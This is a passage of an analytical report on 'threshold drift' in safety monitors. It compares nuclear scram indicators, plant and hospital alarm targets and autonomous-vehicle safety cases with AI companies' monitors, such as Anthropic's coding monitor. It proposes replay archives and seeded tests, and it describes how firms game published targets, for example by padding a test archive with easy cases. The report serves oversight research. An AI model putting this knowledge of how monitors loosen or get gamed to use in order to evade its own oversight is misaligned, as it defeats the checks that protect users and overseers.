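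There is little evidence on whether operators hesitated. In NRC's *Consolidated Response to the 2004 Reactor Oversight Process External Survey*, Pennsylvania's environmental regulators said they had seen no unintended consequences so far, but that some in the industry remained worried about scrams. Industry respondents to a later NRC survey said the oversight process had generally avoided such consequences. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally by a website for nuclear workers, lists 779 US scrams since 2011, of which operators initiated 315, or 40%. Operators therefore still shut reactors down by hand, but none of these sources counts the times they should have done so and didn't. Comparing operators' decisions in simulators before and after the indicator began would have been a better test.

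Counting only automatic shutdowns would remove the incentive to hesitate but would omit many events. The Canadian regulator's data sheet, CNSC's *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)* (2024), specifies the number of automatic trips, although its formula refers to all unplanned ones. In the NukeWorker data, the choice of definition would change the rate by 40%.

NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) found that the average number of scrams per year since 2020 was about half that of 2000 to 2004. The fall could reflect better plants or more hesitant operators. Yearly accident precursors (events or faults that raise the risk of core damage) also fell, by about 60%, and the criteria for counting them stayed relatively consistent, which favours the first explanation. Serious inspection findings fell by about 70%, partly because the thresholds for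 security findings changed.

NRC staff used these trends to support a plan that, together with changes already approved, would cut inspection hours by 38%. NRC (2026) announced in March that it had approved a leaner process. The cut may be reasonable, but with fewer inspections, a further fall in findings will be weaker evidence of safety. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, also wants fewer indicators. Its *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) argues that the NRC should stop counting scrams with complications separately, since the main indicator already includes them.

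### Alarm targets in process plants and hospitals

Process plants track how many alarms each operator has to handle. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* lists a typical target of fewer than 12 an hour, with action required above 18. The magazine Chemical Engineering notes that many plants copy such targets directly from industry guidance. That guidance can be stricter than Emerson's target. The engineering company ABB cites a figure of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* defines an alarm flood as starting at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five.

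These numbers measure workload well, but a plant could meet them all by deleting useful alarms. Hospitals face the same problem with bedside monitors. In a pilot at Boston Medical Center, a cardiac unit cut audible alarms by about 90%, partly by widening the default heart-rate limits, and reported no harm from missed alarms. That is encouraging, but a single unit has few emergencies. If the new limits delayed the alarm in one out of ten emergencies, a unit with ten emergencies would have about a 35% chance of seeing no delay. Replaying recorded heart rhythms from many hospitals through the old and new limits would give a much better estimate of how many more emergencies the new limits would miss.

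### Instruments for vehicles and AI

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe. Safety performance indicators measure whether individual claims in that argument hold. A company might claim, for example, that its remote staff wrongly approve fewer than one in 10,000 requests about school buses. If the measured rate is higher, the argument fails even if nobody has been hurt. These indicators could work well against threshold drift, because the claim would still have to hold after a company loosened its monitor. But the company chooses its own indicators and need not publish them. Checking the school bus claim would also take about 30,000 seeded tests without an error.

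California now requires companies to describe their safety cases. The California DMV chose not to prescribe a standard, and companies need only explain how their evidence supports the argument, not submit all of it. The department wants the state's new counts of failures and stuck cars to reflect performance "rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". However, a change of threshold would show up in those decisions and practices.

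United Nations rules on automated driving require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report certain events to the authorities. These reports can reveal harm and malfunctions, but they are a poor way to detect that a safety monitor's threshold has loosened, because they contain no fixed set of cases to compare over time.

AI companies have no common format for reporting on their monitors. Anthropic has published more than most, but its miss rates for the coding monitor come from different sets of cases, so they can't be used to establish a trend. Only Apollo's retest compares two versions on the same cases. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the monitor would become the default in most of its Claude apps for several plans, but the data in that announcement cover only Claude Code. Running the same archive of cases through every release, separately for each product,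 would make the published figures much more useful.

Most of the methods described here have a record in some other field, but their use against threshold drift in autonomous systems is largely a proposal:

| Method | Already in use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Settings log | Bypass registers in process plants | Logging every exemption and classifier version with its measured misses |
| Replay | Simulation of test drivers' takeovers; Apollo's retest for Anthropic | The same archive for every release, with published results |
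| Seeded tests | Airport baggage screening | Routine tests of remote staff and people supervising agents |
| Random audit | Quality control in factories | Audits of allowed actions, weighted by the monitor's score |
| Control chart | Quality control in factories | A public chart of a monitor's misses |

A method's track record in another field does not prove that it prevents drift. For example, Buser and colleagues showed that seeded tests can measure screeners' performance, but did not test whether the tests stop screeners from becoming less careful.

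### Annoyance, attackers and gaming

Seeded tests interrupt people who are already tired of interruptions. They take little time, since 680 tests at five seconds each add up to less than an hour, which a company could spread over hundreds of users. Losing a train of thought may be a bigger burden than losing the five seconds. Users should know that tests occur, as the airport's screeners did, and a company should leave the tests out of its takeover count.

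Publishing thresholds could help attackers, which is a strong objection for classifiers that guard against misuse. The NRC publishes its scram limits but withholds its security indicator to avoid informing a possible adversary. An AI company could similarly keep its exact thresholds private but publish the direction of each change and its effect on an overall miss rate, while an outside evaluator checks the details. Secrecy is harder to justify for a factory scanner or a car's rule for dark traffic signals, where most dangers don't come from an attacker.

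Companies can also game almost any published target. In the NRC's 2004 survey, the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the plant owner FirstEnergy of running extra siren tests after some had failed, to dilute the failures with passes. If 4 of 40 tests fail, 40 additional passes raise the success rate from 90% to 95%. The group also accused PSEG, another owner, of repeatedly holding a reactor just above 80% power because only reductions of more than 20% counted. In its response, the NRC didn't rule on either accusation by name, but said it had found one plant owner taking inappropriate steps that influenced an indicator, and had changed that indicator to white.

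A company could lower its monitor's measured miss rate in the same way, by adding easy cases to the archive. Fixing the mix of cases in advance would prevent this, and so would having an outside body choose them. That body would have to keep adding new cases, because a company that gets results after every release can gradually learn what the old cases contain.
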